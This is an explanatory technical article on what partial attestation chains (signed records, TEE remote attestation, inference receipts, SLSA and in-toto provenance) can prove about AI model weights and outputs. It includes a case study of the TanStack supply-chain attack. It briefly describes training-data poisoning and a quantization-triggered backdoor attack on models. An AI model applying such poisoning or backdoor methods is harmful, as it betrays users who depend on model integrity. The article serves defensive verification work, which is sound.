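# What partial attestation chains can prove about AI models and their outputs

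## From training data to an answer: the stages and how attestation records them

An attestation is a signed statement about a system, an artifact or a process that another party can check. Engineers who work on AI security want to attach such statements to every step in making and running a model, so that someone who receives an answer can trace it back to the computation that produced it, then to the model, and finally to the training data. Together, these signed records form an attestation chain. Complete chains exist mostly in proposals and prototypes. A customer can realistically hope for a partial chain, in which at least one stage between the training data and the delivered output has no attested record. The difficulty is working out what can be concluded from such a chain.

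There are seven stages between raw data and the answer a customer receives. A developer first assembles a data set. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model computes, to fit that data. Fine-tuning continues this process on smaller, more specialised data, sometimes several times and often at a different company. The developer then stores or publishes the weights as a set of files. Many models next go through a conversion, most often quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision (4 bits each instead of 16, say) so that the model needs less memory. Deployment loads the weights and the software that runs them onto a server. Inference computes a response to a request, and delivery sends that response over the network to the customer.

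### Hashes, signatures and the receipt

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single byte gives a completely different one, and nobody has found a feasible way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. So a hash can stand in for a file that is too large or too secret to share. A weight digest is a hash that identifies one exact set of model weights. It doesn't reveal what the model can do or where it came from, and it is useful only to someone who can compare it with a digest from a source they have reason to trust.

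A signer computes a digital signature from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message, but the signature doesn't show whether the message is true. The verifier (the party that checks the evidence and decides what it supports) also needs evidence that the public key belongs to the supposed signer. A certificate, which is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular party, can provide this. The verifier checks the certificate's signature with another public key, which may have its own certificate, and so on until it reaches a key that it must accept without further evidence. This key is the root of trust.

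These two tools can be used to build a link, a signed record that ties a stage's input to its output. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) describes a full chain of these links. It is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards. The chain has signed records for the training corpus, the weights, quantization (optional), the deployment and each output. Every record after the first contains a hash of the one before it, so an auditor can trace an answer back to the training data, checking a signature at each step. A tree of hashes combines the hashes of millions of documents in the corpus into one, which lets the developer later show that a given document was included without publishing the others.

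This design has no separate record for the training run. The record for the weights contains the run's name and a hash of the corpus record, but the only evidence that the run used that corpus is the signer's word. An unbroken chain of valid signatures can therefore include a step that nobody observed, and trusting one record does not justify trusting the next.

At the customer's end of the chain, a customer sends a prompt x to a provider and gets back an answer y with an inference receipt. The receipt is a signed record that names a model M and contains the weight digest h, a hash of x and a hash of y. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), another IETF draft, specifies a receipt of this kind, with further fields for the time, a unique receipt number and a hash of the hardware's own attestation. M is only a label, and the provider can choose any label. The customer has x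 and y, so they can recompute both hashes and check whether the receipt belongs to this exchange. They can't recompute h, because the weights stay with the provider, so they can only compare it with a value that someone has published for M.

### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

If the provider's ordinary software signs the receipt, the customer has to trust that software and the provider's staff. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are meant to reduce how much the customer has to trust. A TEE is a hardware-isolated area of a machine whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or change, and the hardware can attest to what it loaded there. In remote attestation, a machine gives a distant party signed evidence of the software and configuration it is running.

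*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the procedure for one such technology, which protects whole virtual machines on AMD's server processors from the cloud company that hosts them. Competing designs from Intel and Arm differ mostly in names and low-level details. The AMD procedure runs as follows.

1. A separate security processor on the chip loads the virtual machine's initial memory page by page. For each page it computes a new digest, SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page, address, type, permissions). The digest that remains after the last page is the measurement. One changed byte, or the same pages in another order, gives a different measurement.
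2. The verifier picks a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the virtual machine, which passes it on to the security processor in a 64-byte field that it may fill as it likes.
3. The security processor signs a report of about one kilobyte containing the measurement, the nonce and the firmware version. The signing key derives from secrets that AMD fused into the chip at the factory.
4. The verifier fetches AMD's certificate for that chip, follows the certificates up to AMD's root key, makes sure that AMD has not revoked any of them, and checks the signature on the report.
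5. The verifier checks that the nonce is its own, that debugging is off and that the firmware is recent enough. It then compares the measurement with a reference value, a known-good hash.

After the fourth step the verifier has learned only that genuine AMD hardware produced the report. Everything it learns about the software comes from the fifth, which depends on a reference value that means something. Somebody has to compute the expected measurement in advance, from components whose builds come out identical to the last byte; a timestamp buried in one program file is enough to spoil the match. And a match establishes identity, nothing more. If the software has a backdoor, the hardware will measure the backdoored version quite accurately. (Asad and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on the chip from the guarantee, and attackers have broken older parts by software alone.)

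The measurement also typically covers only the firmware, the operating system kernel, the initial file system, the kernel's settings and the processor's starting state. It does not cover what the machine reads from disk or downloads afterwards, and model weights, which can run to hundreds of gigabytes, are ordinarily loaded that way. So h does not follow from the measurement alone. Language models also do most of their computation on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the usual remedy, in which the verifier collects one signed report from the main processor and another from the GPU, and the hardware encrypts the traffic between them.

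The IETF's RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), defines the terms used here for the parties. The attester is the system that produces evidence about itself, here the provider's virtual machine. The endorser, here AMD, vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign. The verifier appraises the evidence against reference values from a reference value provider and issues a result. The relying party, here the customer, acts on that result. RFC 9334 allows one organisation to hold several roles, so a customer should check which ones the provider holds. If the provider operates the machine, publishes the reference values and runs the verification service, the customer is relying on the provider's assessment of itself, although AMD still vouches for the machine's ability to measure and sign.

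Birkholz and colleagues also discuss freshness, the assurance that evidence belongs to the present request and is not a replay. A nonce proves that the attester signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce, but the values in the report may be much older. A server that launched three weeks ago can sign a fresh report today with a measurement that still describes its state at launch.

### What the signer is in a position to know

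The word "attestation" covers both remote attestation and a much looser practice from software security. *Software attestations*, part of the industry specification Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), warns against confusing the two. A software attestation has a subject (one or more files, identified by hash) and a predicate (any claim about those files). Anyone with a key can sign one, so a verifier who has checked the signature still has to ask how the signer got the information.

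The hardware in a TEE computes the measurement itself from bytes that pass through it, so its evidence is first-hand but extremely narrow. A build service, such as GitHub Actions or Google Cloud Build, turns customers' source code into finished programs. Its evidence is less direct, since it can report which instructions it ran and on what top-level input. SLSA's *Build* levels grade how trustworthy that report is. Level 1 requires only that a record exist, and forging it is trivial. At level 2, the hosted service generates and signs the record itself. Level 3 requires a hardened service, where the customer's own build steps cannot reach the signing key and one run cannot interfere with another.

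Even a hardened service does not observe everything in the records it signs. Under version 1.0 of the specification, SLSA's *Producing artifacts* lets the customer supply the hashes of the output files and, at level 2, the list of dependencies, and it asks only for a best effort to make that list complete. These rules were not designed for model training, but they can be applied to it fairly easily. A training service that followed them would vouch for the script it ran, but the list of data sets it signed might have come from the customer.

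Some attestations are companies' statements about themselves. Sharif's sample record for a training corpus has one field stating that every document has a licence and another giving the number of suspected poisoned documents as zero. No machine could have measured the first of these. *Attested* here means that the company has put its name to the claim, so it cannot later deny having made it, and a regulator or court may hold the company to it. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, in which the developers write a manifest at each of five stages (two phases of training, conversion, deployment and evaluation) and keep a copy beside the files it describes. This is good practice and would help the team a great deal in finding its own mistakes. If the team signed the manifests, outsiders would have an account that nobody could quietly revise, but it would still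 be the team's own account. SLSA explicitly does not address organisations that intentionally produce malicious software.

The digest h in the customer's receipt can belong to any of these categories. If an employee typed h into a configuration file and the server copies it into every receipt, h is the company's statement about itself, even when a key inside a TEE signs the receipt. If hardware-measured software computes h from the weight files while loading them, the evidence is much closer to a hardware report.

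### Which stages have records today

Attestation practice is most settled for finished weights. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a format for signing models, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports its integration into two large catalogues, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle. NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it, with one signature over a list that contains a hash of every file. Someone who downloads the model can use the signature to confirm that the files are the ones NVIDIA released, but not to verify anything that happened before signing.

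A signature on a model's original weights often doesn't cover the file people run. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a file format popular for running quantized models on one's own computer. Of the 198 that contained a model file, none recorded enough for an outsider to redo the quantization and get the same bytes. All 198 omitted the build environment, meaning the compiler, the type of processor and the floating-point settings. Some files could still be rebuilt. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai supplied two settings the publishers had left out and rebuilt seven of eight files exactly, though they failed with an older release and did not try the rest of the sample. Without such a rebuild, a signature on the original weights gives a user no reason to accept one quantized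 file over another.

Hardware evidence has become practical for deployment and inference. On a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, Asad and Grunseid found that running inference inside a TEE reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% when the software was configured well, and by 30 to 40% with default set-ups. Receipts for individual answers are less mature. Sharif wrote in March 2026 that no production system signed each output with a signature that tied it to a model version and to training data, and Tsyrulnikov's format was still a draft that July. A signature on y also covers the delivery stage, because it lets the customer detect any change made to the answer after signing.

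Training rarely has attested records, and the reason that is hardest to overcome is that anyone who wants evidence about a run has to collect it during the run and decide in advance what to collect. A provider can start attesting inference tomorrow for a model it trained last year, but it can't do the same for the training. A hash that the developer takes now can record which files exist now, but it cannot show that a past run read them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a training record would need: identifiers and hashes of the data sets with the rules for sampling from them, the training code and its settings, the software environment, the optimizer and random seeds, the type of hardware, and checksums of the logs and of the resulting files.

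Training inside a TEE is also slower. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10 to 13% on eight GPUs in one machine, much more than for inference. They did not measure traffic between machines, which they regard as structurally harder, and the largest training runs use thousands of machines. Developers also treat their data and recipes as trade secrets, so many would not want to publish the records even if making them added no overhead. Developers often leave out this information even when disclosing it requires no signature or special hardware. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, and found that 29.6% listed a base model and 7.1% listed training data sets.

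## What follows when some stages are not attested

Take the partial chain a customer is most likely to meet. A provider runs a model inside a TEE and attaches an inference receipt to every answer, and no other stage has a record. The customer holds the prompt x, the answer y and the receipt, which contains the weight digest h. What follows from these depends on six assumptions:

1. The hardware is sound. The vendor's root key is genuine, and nobody has broken the chip's isolation or extracted its signing key.
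2. The measurement in the hardware's report matches a reference value for a particular piece of serving software, which the customer has reason to trust.
3. The key that signed the receipt exists only inside that environment.
4. The serving software computes h from the weights it loads, runs the model on x with those weights, and signs a receipt only for the answer that comes out.
5. The receipt belongs to this exchange. Its hashes match the customer's own copies of x and y, and it is not a replay.
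6. Nobody can construct two sets of weights with the same hash.

If all six hold, then some weights with digest h produced y from x. The customer can check the signature and the hashes of x and y directly, but has to trust the chip and the serving software or rely on someone else's inspection of them. In the draft standard for receipts, Tsyrulnikov notes that a receipt is only evidence, and that a verifier has to appraise the platform's own attestation before the receipt can establish that anything ran in a TEE. A customer who skips that appraisal knows only that whoever holds the key signed these hashes.

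### Why the receipt leaves the training open

None of the six assumptions covers where the weights came from, so no claim about training follows from them. Suppose a developer trains a model once on a clean corpus and once on a corpus containing poisoned documents. The provider can load either set of weights into the same software on the same chip, and both will yield valid receipts. The digests will differ, but the customer cannot tell which digest belongs to which corpus. The prototype in *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) has the same limit, because it ties a deployed model to a verified file but does not record which data sets and training steps produced the model.

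The point also works in numbers. Say a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer used banned data (B), and then receives a valid receipt (R). Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(B | R) = P(R | B) × P(B) / [P(R | B) × P(B) + P(R | not B) × P(not B)]

A valid receipt is equally likely whether or not the data was banned. If that likelihood is 99%, allowing for occasional outages, the result is 0.99 × 0.10 / (0.99 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.90) = 0.10. The 0.99 cancels, as any other likelihood would, so the customer's estimate is still 10%.

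A company's decision to offer receipts can be evidence about its training data, if companies with clean data are more likely to offer them. Suppose 60% of developers with clean data offer receipts and only 40% of those with banned data do. The probability that a developer offering receipts used banned data then falls from 10% to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.54), or about 7%. This update would be the same whatever the receipts contained. It would probably shrink as receipts became standard, because attesting inference reveals nothing about training, so developers that used banned data would have little reason to refuse.

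Even if training is not attested, a receipt can show that the weights existed by a certain date, because a file has to exist before anyone can hash it. If a customer received a receipt with digest h on 3 March, the weights were complete by then, and the training data contained no document written later. Anyone who did not receive the receipt that day needs a timestamp they can trust, since a provider could backdate it. Sharif lists false timestamps among the threats to a chain and suggests independent timestamping services as the remedy.

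### Gaps at other positions

A chain can also break after training, and the verifier loses something different each time.

| Stage with no record | What the verifier can still conclude | What could happen unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Weights with digest h produced the answer | The developer used banned or poisoned data |
| Conversion | The developer released weights with digest a, and weights with digest b produced the answer | The weights behind b come from another model, or somebody altered them |
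| Deployment | The developer released weights with digest h | The provider runs a different model |
| Delivery | A machine was running weights with digest h | Somebody edited or replaced the answer before it reached the customer |

A missing conversion record is easy to overlook, because the developer's signature and the receipt are both valid. Their digests necessarily differ after quantization, however, and nothing connects them. Sharif describes two threats at this stage. Someone may pass off a quantized model as a version of a well-known one, or an attacker may prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized, an attack for which Sharif cites a success rate of 88.7%. The draft's safeguard is a signed record of the error each layer picked up in conversion, which lets a verifier reject files with abnormally large errors. That should catch crude substitutions.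 It would help much less if the attacker had tuned the full-precision weights so that ordinary rounding brought out the bad behaviour, because the conversion would then be done correctly and the record would be accurate. The gap can often be closed afterwards, because anyone with the original weights and the complete recipe can redo the conversion and compare hashes, as Liu and Tsai did for seven quantized files.

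When the deployment record is missing, the developer's signature covers only the files at rest. Someone who downloads the files and runs them can check them by hashing, but a customer who buys answers over the internet cannot confirm that the answers came from those files. An incomplete check can leave a customer in nearly the same position. In Sharif's procedure for checking a single answer, the last step, comparing the weight hash with known-good versions, is optional. A customer who skips it has a valid signature but has not compared the digest with anything.

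Reasoning from how a system is set up is weaker evidence for a missing stage than an attestation. For example, if only the release process can write to the company's model store, and the servers read only from that store, one can infer that the servers are running the released weights. This inference has some value, but a mistake by a single administrator can invalidate it. SLSA advises against this kind of inference, citing experience that access rules are almost impossible to get right and keep right, and asks for an explicit attestation instead.

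The unattested stage can also be inference. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training platform that hashes each job's input and output files and signs the result, but its records cover only the training step. Someone who has such a record but no inference receipt knows how a set of weights was produced, but not whether those weights were ever used to answer a question. The two records can be linked only if the training job's output digest matches the digest in the receipt, and any unrecorded conversion in between prevents this. A missing training record does not weaken the inference record, however. By contrast, when a single machine starts up, each layer of software measures the next before launching it, so a bad early layer undermines everything after it.

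### What a late link is good for

Even without a training record, receipts can help a customer check whether a provider has changed models. Suppose a hospital tested a model in March and wants to know whether the answers it gets in June come from the same model. If the receipts from both months have the same digest h, the same weights answered on both dates, but other weights may have answered in between. A customer who cares about continuity therefore needs receipts from the whole period. SLSA's rules for source code handle a similar problem by counting a protection only from the revision at which it began and restarting the count after any lapse. Identical weights can also behave differently under a new system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), and the same numbers saved in two file formats can have different digests.

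Receipts can also expose false claims, because the provider has signed them and can't easily disown them. If the provider announced that it had retired a model in April and a customer holds a May receipt with that model's digest h, either the announcement or the receipt is wrong. The same receipt would contradict a developer's claim that the training run behind h began in June. So a partial chain can sometimes refute a statement about training even though it can't confirm one.

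A partial chain may be most valuable as a place to attach evidence that turns up later. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a training record should contain and proposes that developers bind signed claims about data, code and environment to the digest of the model they describe. A verifier can then gather the claims that have accumulated under that digest. The customer in the earlier example put the probability that the model had learned from banned data at 10%. Suppose that a year later an auditor gains access to the developer's logs and reports that the weights with digest h did learn from such data. If the auditor would report this in 80% of the cases where it is true and in 5% of those where it isn't, the probability rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. A customer with stored receipts can apply that figure to every answer whose receipt contains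 h. A customer without receipts might think it equally likely that the model with digest h or some other model produced the answers. If the suspicion about the other model is still 10%, the figure for any one answer is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 37%.

Some evidence is available after a training run only if the developer prepared for it during the run. For example, the certificates in *Training Witnesses* (2026) let a verifier check whether a given sample was used in training.

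### How software engineers handle partial chains

Software engineers have dealt with incomplete chains for much longer, and SLSA's levels are their best-known attempt to grade them. Each level describes the trustworthiness of one build and its provenance, which is SLSA's term for the record of the build. The levels are not transitive, so a program can reach Level 3 while containing libraries that have no provenance.

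SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* explains why a program's level doesn't depend on its components' levels. If a program could reach a level only when all its components had reached it, everyone would have to start at the far end of the supply chain and wait for each stage in turn. According to SLSA, this order would be backwards because it would put the least risky components first. With independent ratings, everyone can work at once. A full chain also has no natural end, since a compiler is itself built with an earlier compiler, and so on back, so in practice all software chains are partial. SLSA's guide to checking dependencies says that some of them will always be at Level 0 (no record) and that a verifier nearly always needs a rule for where to stop.

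Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification added a separate set of levels for source code, from version control alone at Level 1 to review by two trusted people at Level 4. A project's source records start on the day it adopts them, and SLSA does not cover earlier revisions.

A trusted verifier can also do the checking for users. It appraises a whole bundle of records against a policy and signs a verification summary, and users check only that summary. The producer doesn't have to reveal the details of its build process to users, which should appeal to AI developers who treat their recipes as secrets. But a dishonest or compromised verifier can sign a false summary.

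A summary may count a program's dependencies by level (the specification's example has five at Level 3, seven at Level 2 and one at Level 1). An empty count means that the program has no dependencies, while a missing count means that the verifier makes no claim about them. Likewise, a missing training field in a receipt should be read as no claim about training, though a hurried customer could easily take it to mean that the training had no problems.

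The remaining option is to repeat the work. Independent rebuilders compile the same source code and should get a byte-for-byte identical file if the build is reproducible. A mismatch points to tampering or to a difference in the inputs. SLSA lists three limits: rebuilding does not protect against bad source code or bad dependencies, one attack can compromise every rebuilder that runs the same vulnerable software, and owners of closed-source programs rarely want to share their code.

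*in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) argues that securing each stage separately is not enough, citing an attack on the operating system Linux Mint. Every package in its disk image was signed, yet attackers who broke into a web server redirected users to a modified image and built a network of a hundred hijacked machines within a couple of hours. The paper's framework, also called in-toto, has the project's owner sign a layout that lists the required steps, the keys that may sign for each, and the files that should pass from one step to the next. Whoever performs a step signs a record with hashes of its inputs and outputs. At the end, the user's software checks that every step has enough valid records and that the hashes match from step to step, and verification fails if a record is missing.

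An attacker who steals one step's key can forge that step but not the others. Torres-Arias and colleagues estimated that their three deployments could have addressed between 83% and 100% of the historical attacks they studied. They assumed that developers' own machines were secure and that no developer was malicious. An SLSA (2025) guest post combines the two approaches for a JavaScript package. Its policy requires the build to start from the exact commit in the source record, and the registry to release the exact file in the build record. A verifier then condenses everything into one signed summary, which users can reject if it is more than a day old.

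The owner of a layout declares in advance which steps exist, so a missing record counts as a failure. Customers of AI companies have no such declaration, so they can't tell a model that was never fine-tuned from one whose fine-tuning wasn't recorded.

### The TanStack compromise

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package versions, all with cryptographically valid provenance, across 42 packages belonging to TanStack, an open-source project whose code many web applications use. GitLab's advisory database lists two malicious versions of each package. The attackers published them in about six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

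The attackers got their own code to run inside TanStack's automated release process through storage it shared with a less trusted process. They then took over the identity that the release process uses for publishing, so they did not need to steal a maintainer's password or forge a signature. The records correctly listed TanStack's repository, its release workflow and the build service.

Security firms widely reported that the packages had SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) repeated this and called it the first documented case of its kind on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. SLSA disputes the level in its own analysis. The provenance built into npm reaches only Level 2, which does not require builds to be isolated from one another. Level 3 forbids a build from tampering with a cache that another uses, reaching the platform's signing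 secrets, or influencing the environment of a later build. The attack did all three. SLSA has an interest in defending its top level, but the specification explicitly prohibits cache poisoning, so the correction looks right.

The confusion was possible partly because a valid signature does not establish the SLSA level. Under SLSA's procedure, the verifier keeps its own list of build services and the level to which it trusts each one, and looks up the level there. People who inferred "Level 3" directly from "valid attestation" had skipped this step.

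SLSA also acknowledges that the usual checks would have passed the malicious packages, because the build service, repository and workflow were all as expected. Monitoring could have caught the problem within minutes, because both of the runs that published packages ended with a status of failed. A rebuild from the same source on separate machines would have produced a different file. Even Level 3 moves trust rather than removing it, because projects on GitHub currently reach it by using a shared workflow and then depend on whoever controls that workflow.

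Hartman concluded that the provenance shows only which pipeline built the package, a limit like the one on inference receipts. The records were true, but to conclude from them that this was the package TanStack meant to release, a user also had to assume that only the intended code had run in the pipeline, which was false. Relying on an attested training run would require a similar assumption. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) warns that an attacker who compromises the training environment can obtain valid provenance for a poisoned run. If 95% of clean runs and 20% of runs with banned data end up with a valid record of clean training, such a record would lower the customer's 10% suspicion to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.855), or about 2%. That is a much larger reduction than a receipt can provide, but the remaining doubt depends on how often a run with banned data can get a valid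 record.

### How far the comparison holds for models

Much of the software toolkit carries over easily to models. A developer could sign a layout for a training pipeline, and the isolation rules that TanStack's release process lacked would suit a training cluster equally well. Few developers have done this so far. The abstract of a talk at an OpenSSF (2026) event in October describes AI models as still outside frameworks such as SLSA and in-toto, and lists unverifiable training environments and fragmented lineage among the gaps.

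The comparison fails most clearly at rebuilding. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* points out that an independent party can recompile ordinary software and detect tampering from a mismatched hash, but cannot do this for trained weights, because differences in drivers, system software and other parts of the environment can change the numerical results. Computers round after every arithmetic step, so the order of additions matters. In standard double precision, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, while 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0. Thousands of processors adding up their results in slightly varying order will produce slightly different weights, and so a different hash. A developer can sometimes force the order, at some loss of speed, but a rebuilder would still have to pay for the whole training run again. When the hashes don't match, nobody can tell whether the cause was tampering or rounding,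 so anyone using the file has to trust whoever signed the record.

Tracing a model to its origin is also less useful than tracing a program to its source code. SLSA's principle is to trust code over individuals, because people can read and analyse code. A training corpus is too large to read. The sample corpus in Sharif's draft has 15 million documents, and Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model. That would be one in 60,000 documents of the sample corpus. Even with a perfect record of which corpus went into the run, a verifier could have no practical way of finding the poisoned documents.

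SLSA's argument for non-transitive levels is weaker here too. It rests on the idea that distant components are the least risky and that users can deal with them one at a time. A programmer can replace a bad library and rebuild. A company that fine-tunes another developer's base model can keep flawless records of its own work, but most of the finished model's abilities, and possibly some unnoticed behaviour, come from the base. The company can't replace the base without starting again. For a fine-tuned model, the early stage without a record may well be the riskiest one.

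## Identifying the weights that were loaded

An inference receipt identifies the model that answered only if the serving software computed the digest h from the weights it then used. Services vary widely in how well they can show this. "The model" can mean a name, a signed release, a weight digest, or the weights in a server's memory, and it helps to keep these separate.

*Model Signature Verification*, NVIDIA's guide to checking the models that run in its packaged inference software, NIM, describes several steps between a model's name and its files. A company that wants Llama 3.1 70B downloads a NIM container named *llama-3.1-70b-instruct*. The container offers one or more profiles, which combine settings such as numerical precision and number of GPUs. A manifest inside the container maps each profile to a version tag in NVIDIA's catalogue, and the tag refers to a set of files that NVIDIA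 has signed. In the guide's example the tag is *bf16-tool-calling-fix*, which suggests that an earlier version under the same name had a fault.

A model's name can stay the same while the files behind it change. A signed release is a specific set of files with a publisher's signature, and a weight digest identifies the exact bytes of the weights. The GPUs compute with the weights in memory, which the server may have read from another copy, converted, or combined with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a model.

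Customers of hosted services learn even less from a model's name. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes each request for an open model to one of several providers. According to *Forty Questions* (2026), some providers declare precisions from 16 bits down to 4, others declare none, and their prices for the same model differ by up to thirtyfold. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offered OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B and found that the best scored 9.5 points higher than the worst on AIME 2025, a mathematics test.

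### From measured code to measured weights

A service can attest all its code without attesting the weights, which it normally reads from disk after the launch measurement. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* lists what the hardware evidence covers in the AI company's encrypted inference service: the firmware, the kernel, the inference software, the container policy, and the GPU's firmware and driver, but not the weights. Cohere's *Security Model* likewise lists substituted or tampered code among the attacks that attestation should detect. The omission matters less for Cohere's main purpose, keeping prompts secret from whoever operates the machines.

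There are four ways to get a weight digest into the evidence. The strongest is to put the weights inside the image that the hardware measures. Passing hundreds of gigabytes through the chip's page-by-page measurement would be slow, so a service would more likely package the weights in a container. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how a measurement can extend to containers. At launch, the host puts the hash of a policy into a field of the hardware's report. The policy lists the digests of the container images that may run, and measured software inside the virtual machine enforces it. If the weights are in one of those images, nobody can swap them without changing the report. But every software patch also changes the image digest, so a customer who sees a new value can't tell whether the weights changed. Tinfoil (2026), which sells inference inside TEEs, also notes that much of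 the image is common to all models, and prefers to keep one image and attach different weights to it.

Tinfoil therefore keeps the weights on a disk that the operating system checks block by block. A tool splits the disk image into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each block to 32 bytes. It packs 128 of these hashes into a new block, hashes that block, and repeats until a single root hash remains. For 140 gigabytes of weights, this takes about 34 million blocks and four rounds of packing, and the hashes add about 0.8% to the size. The root hash goes into the configuration that the hardware measures at launch. When the inference software reads a block, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes it, follows the tree of hashes up to the root, and returns an error if the result doesn't match.

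In this design, the hardware measures the root hash and the code that enforces it, not the weights themselves. The server can't read any bytes from that disk that don't match the root hash, but the measured configuration must also make it load the model from there. In Tinfoil's tests, loading from a fast drive took about 80% longer with the check. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, inference runs at full speed.

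Measured loader software can instead hash the weights at startup. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the attested container image contains the expected digests of the weights, tokenizer and configuration, and a loader checks the downloaded files against them before the inference engine may load the model. Imamura describes a more flexible version, in which an open-source server hashes whatever weights it loads and writes the digest into the hardware-signed evidence. The verifier can trust the digest because the server's code is public.

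If the loader hashes a file on disk and the inference engine then reads the file again, a malicious host can replace it in between. Tinfoil gives this as its reason for not relying on a signature check at load time. A loader can prevent this by copying the file into the TEE's protected memory, then hashing and loading that copy. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, identified a similar vulnerability when the main processor hashes the weights and then sends them to the GPU. They proposed hashing on the GPU, but said hardware attestation of the result would have to wait for newer Intel technology.

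The weakest evidence is a digest that an application copies from a settings file. Even when the hardware signs it, the digest is still only the company's own claim. An operator could falsify it by editing a line of text, but would have to defeat measured code or find a gap in it to falsify a digest from the other three methods. Some services openly label self-reported values. Darkbloom, for example, describes the security settings in its provider records "as signed by the provider".

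### A deployed service, step by step

Tinfoil documents its method in enough detail to trace it from the public files to the customer. Its *Model weights* uses Google's Gemma 4 31B as an example, and its *Backend infrastructure* describes the boot process and the customer-side checks.

1. The operator chooses a repository on Hugging Face and one exact saved version of it, here the one whose identifier begins 419b2efe. Tinfoil's open-source tool, modelwrap, downloads the files, checks them against Hugging Face's checksums, and packs them into a read-only disk image. The image's root hash begins 0900ca6b.
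2. The operator puts the root hash into a configuration file, along with the digests of the containers, and saves the file in a GitHub repository, which for Tinfoil's own service is public.
3. For each release, an automated process on GitHub computes the measurement that the hardware should report, signs it, and adds it to a public log that accepts additions but no edits.
4. When the server boots, the processor measures the firmware, the kernel and the kernel's settings. Those settings include the SHA-256 hash of the configuration file.
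5. The boot software checks the configuration file against that hash, attaches the weight disk under dm-verity, and checks the GPU's own attestation. If the GPU fails, the boot stops.
6. The inference server starts and loads the weights from a folder whose name contains the root hash.
7. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software checks the hardware report up to the chip maker's root key and compares its measurement with the signed one from step 3. It also checks that its encrypted connection ends at a key listed in the report.

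After step 7 the customer knows that the server matches a published release, and the release's configuration file gives the root hash. To check that this hash matches Google's files, somebody has to run modelwrap on the same saved version of the files and compare the root hashes. The tool fixes the exact versions of its packing programs, which pkg.go.dev's *modelwrap* lists, because another version might arrange the bytes differently. Tinfoil also numbers its file layouts, and a new layout gives the same weights a different root hash.

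Two details limit what the customer learns. The configuration sets the name that customers see, *gemma-4-31b-it*, separately from the folder that holds the weights, and the inference software would accept any name. The router that passes requests to Tinfoil's model servers accepts a server if it matches the *latest* release. If Tinfoil published a release with different weights, the check would still pass, although the change would appear in the public log. Tinfoil has a feature in beta that holds a service to one chosen release.

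### What a signed release vouches for

A company that downloads weights and runs them itself can rely on the publisher's signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format that NVIDIA and others use, in which one signature covers a manifest of file hashes. The files can include the weights, configuration, tokenizer and data sets. The signature sits in a separate file, so the signer doesn't have to repackage anything. Because the signature covers the whole list, the check fails if someone combines the weights of one release with the tokenizer of another. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

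How much the signature proves depends on the key. OMS accepts company certificates, self-issued certificates, bare keys, and Sigstore, a free signing service. A self-issued certificate shows only that the same key signed each time, and the user must find out some other way whose key it is. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends using the service instead. Sigstore issues a certificate that names a developer's account or an automated workflow and is valid just long enough to sign one model. A public log records each signing, so an insider who signs a rogue model in the company's name leaves a trace.

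The signature identifies the publisher, who may not be the developer. NVIDIA's signature on Llama 3.1 shows that NVIDIA released those files, though Meta trained the model. Google says the signature's guarantee holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy, and Sigstore describes provenance for machine-learning workflows as a future step. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing during training and checking the signature at every later use, because model hubs don't show that an uploaded file matches what the training was meant to produce. A valid signature also doesn't show that a release is current. If NVIDIA signed the version that needed the tool-calling fix, that signature will still verify.

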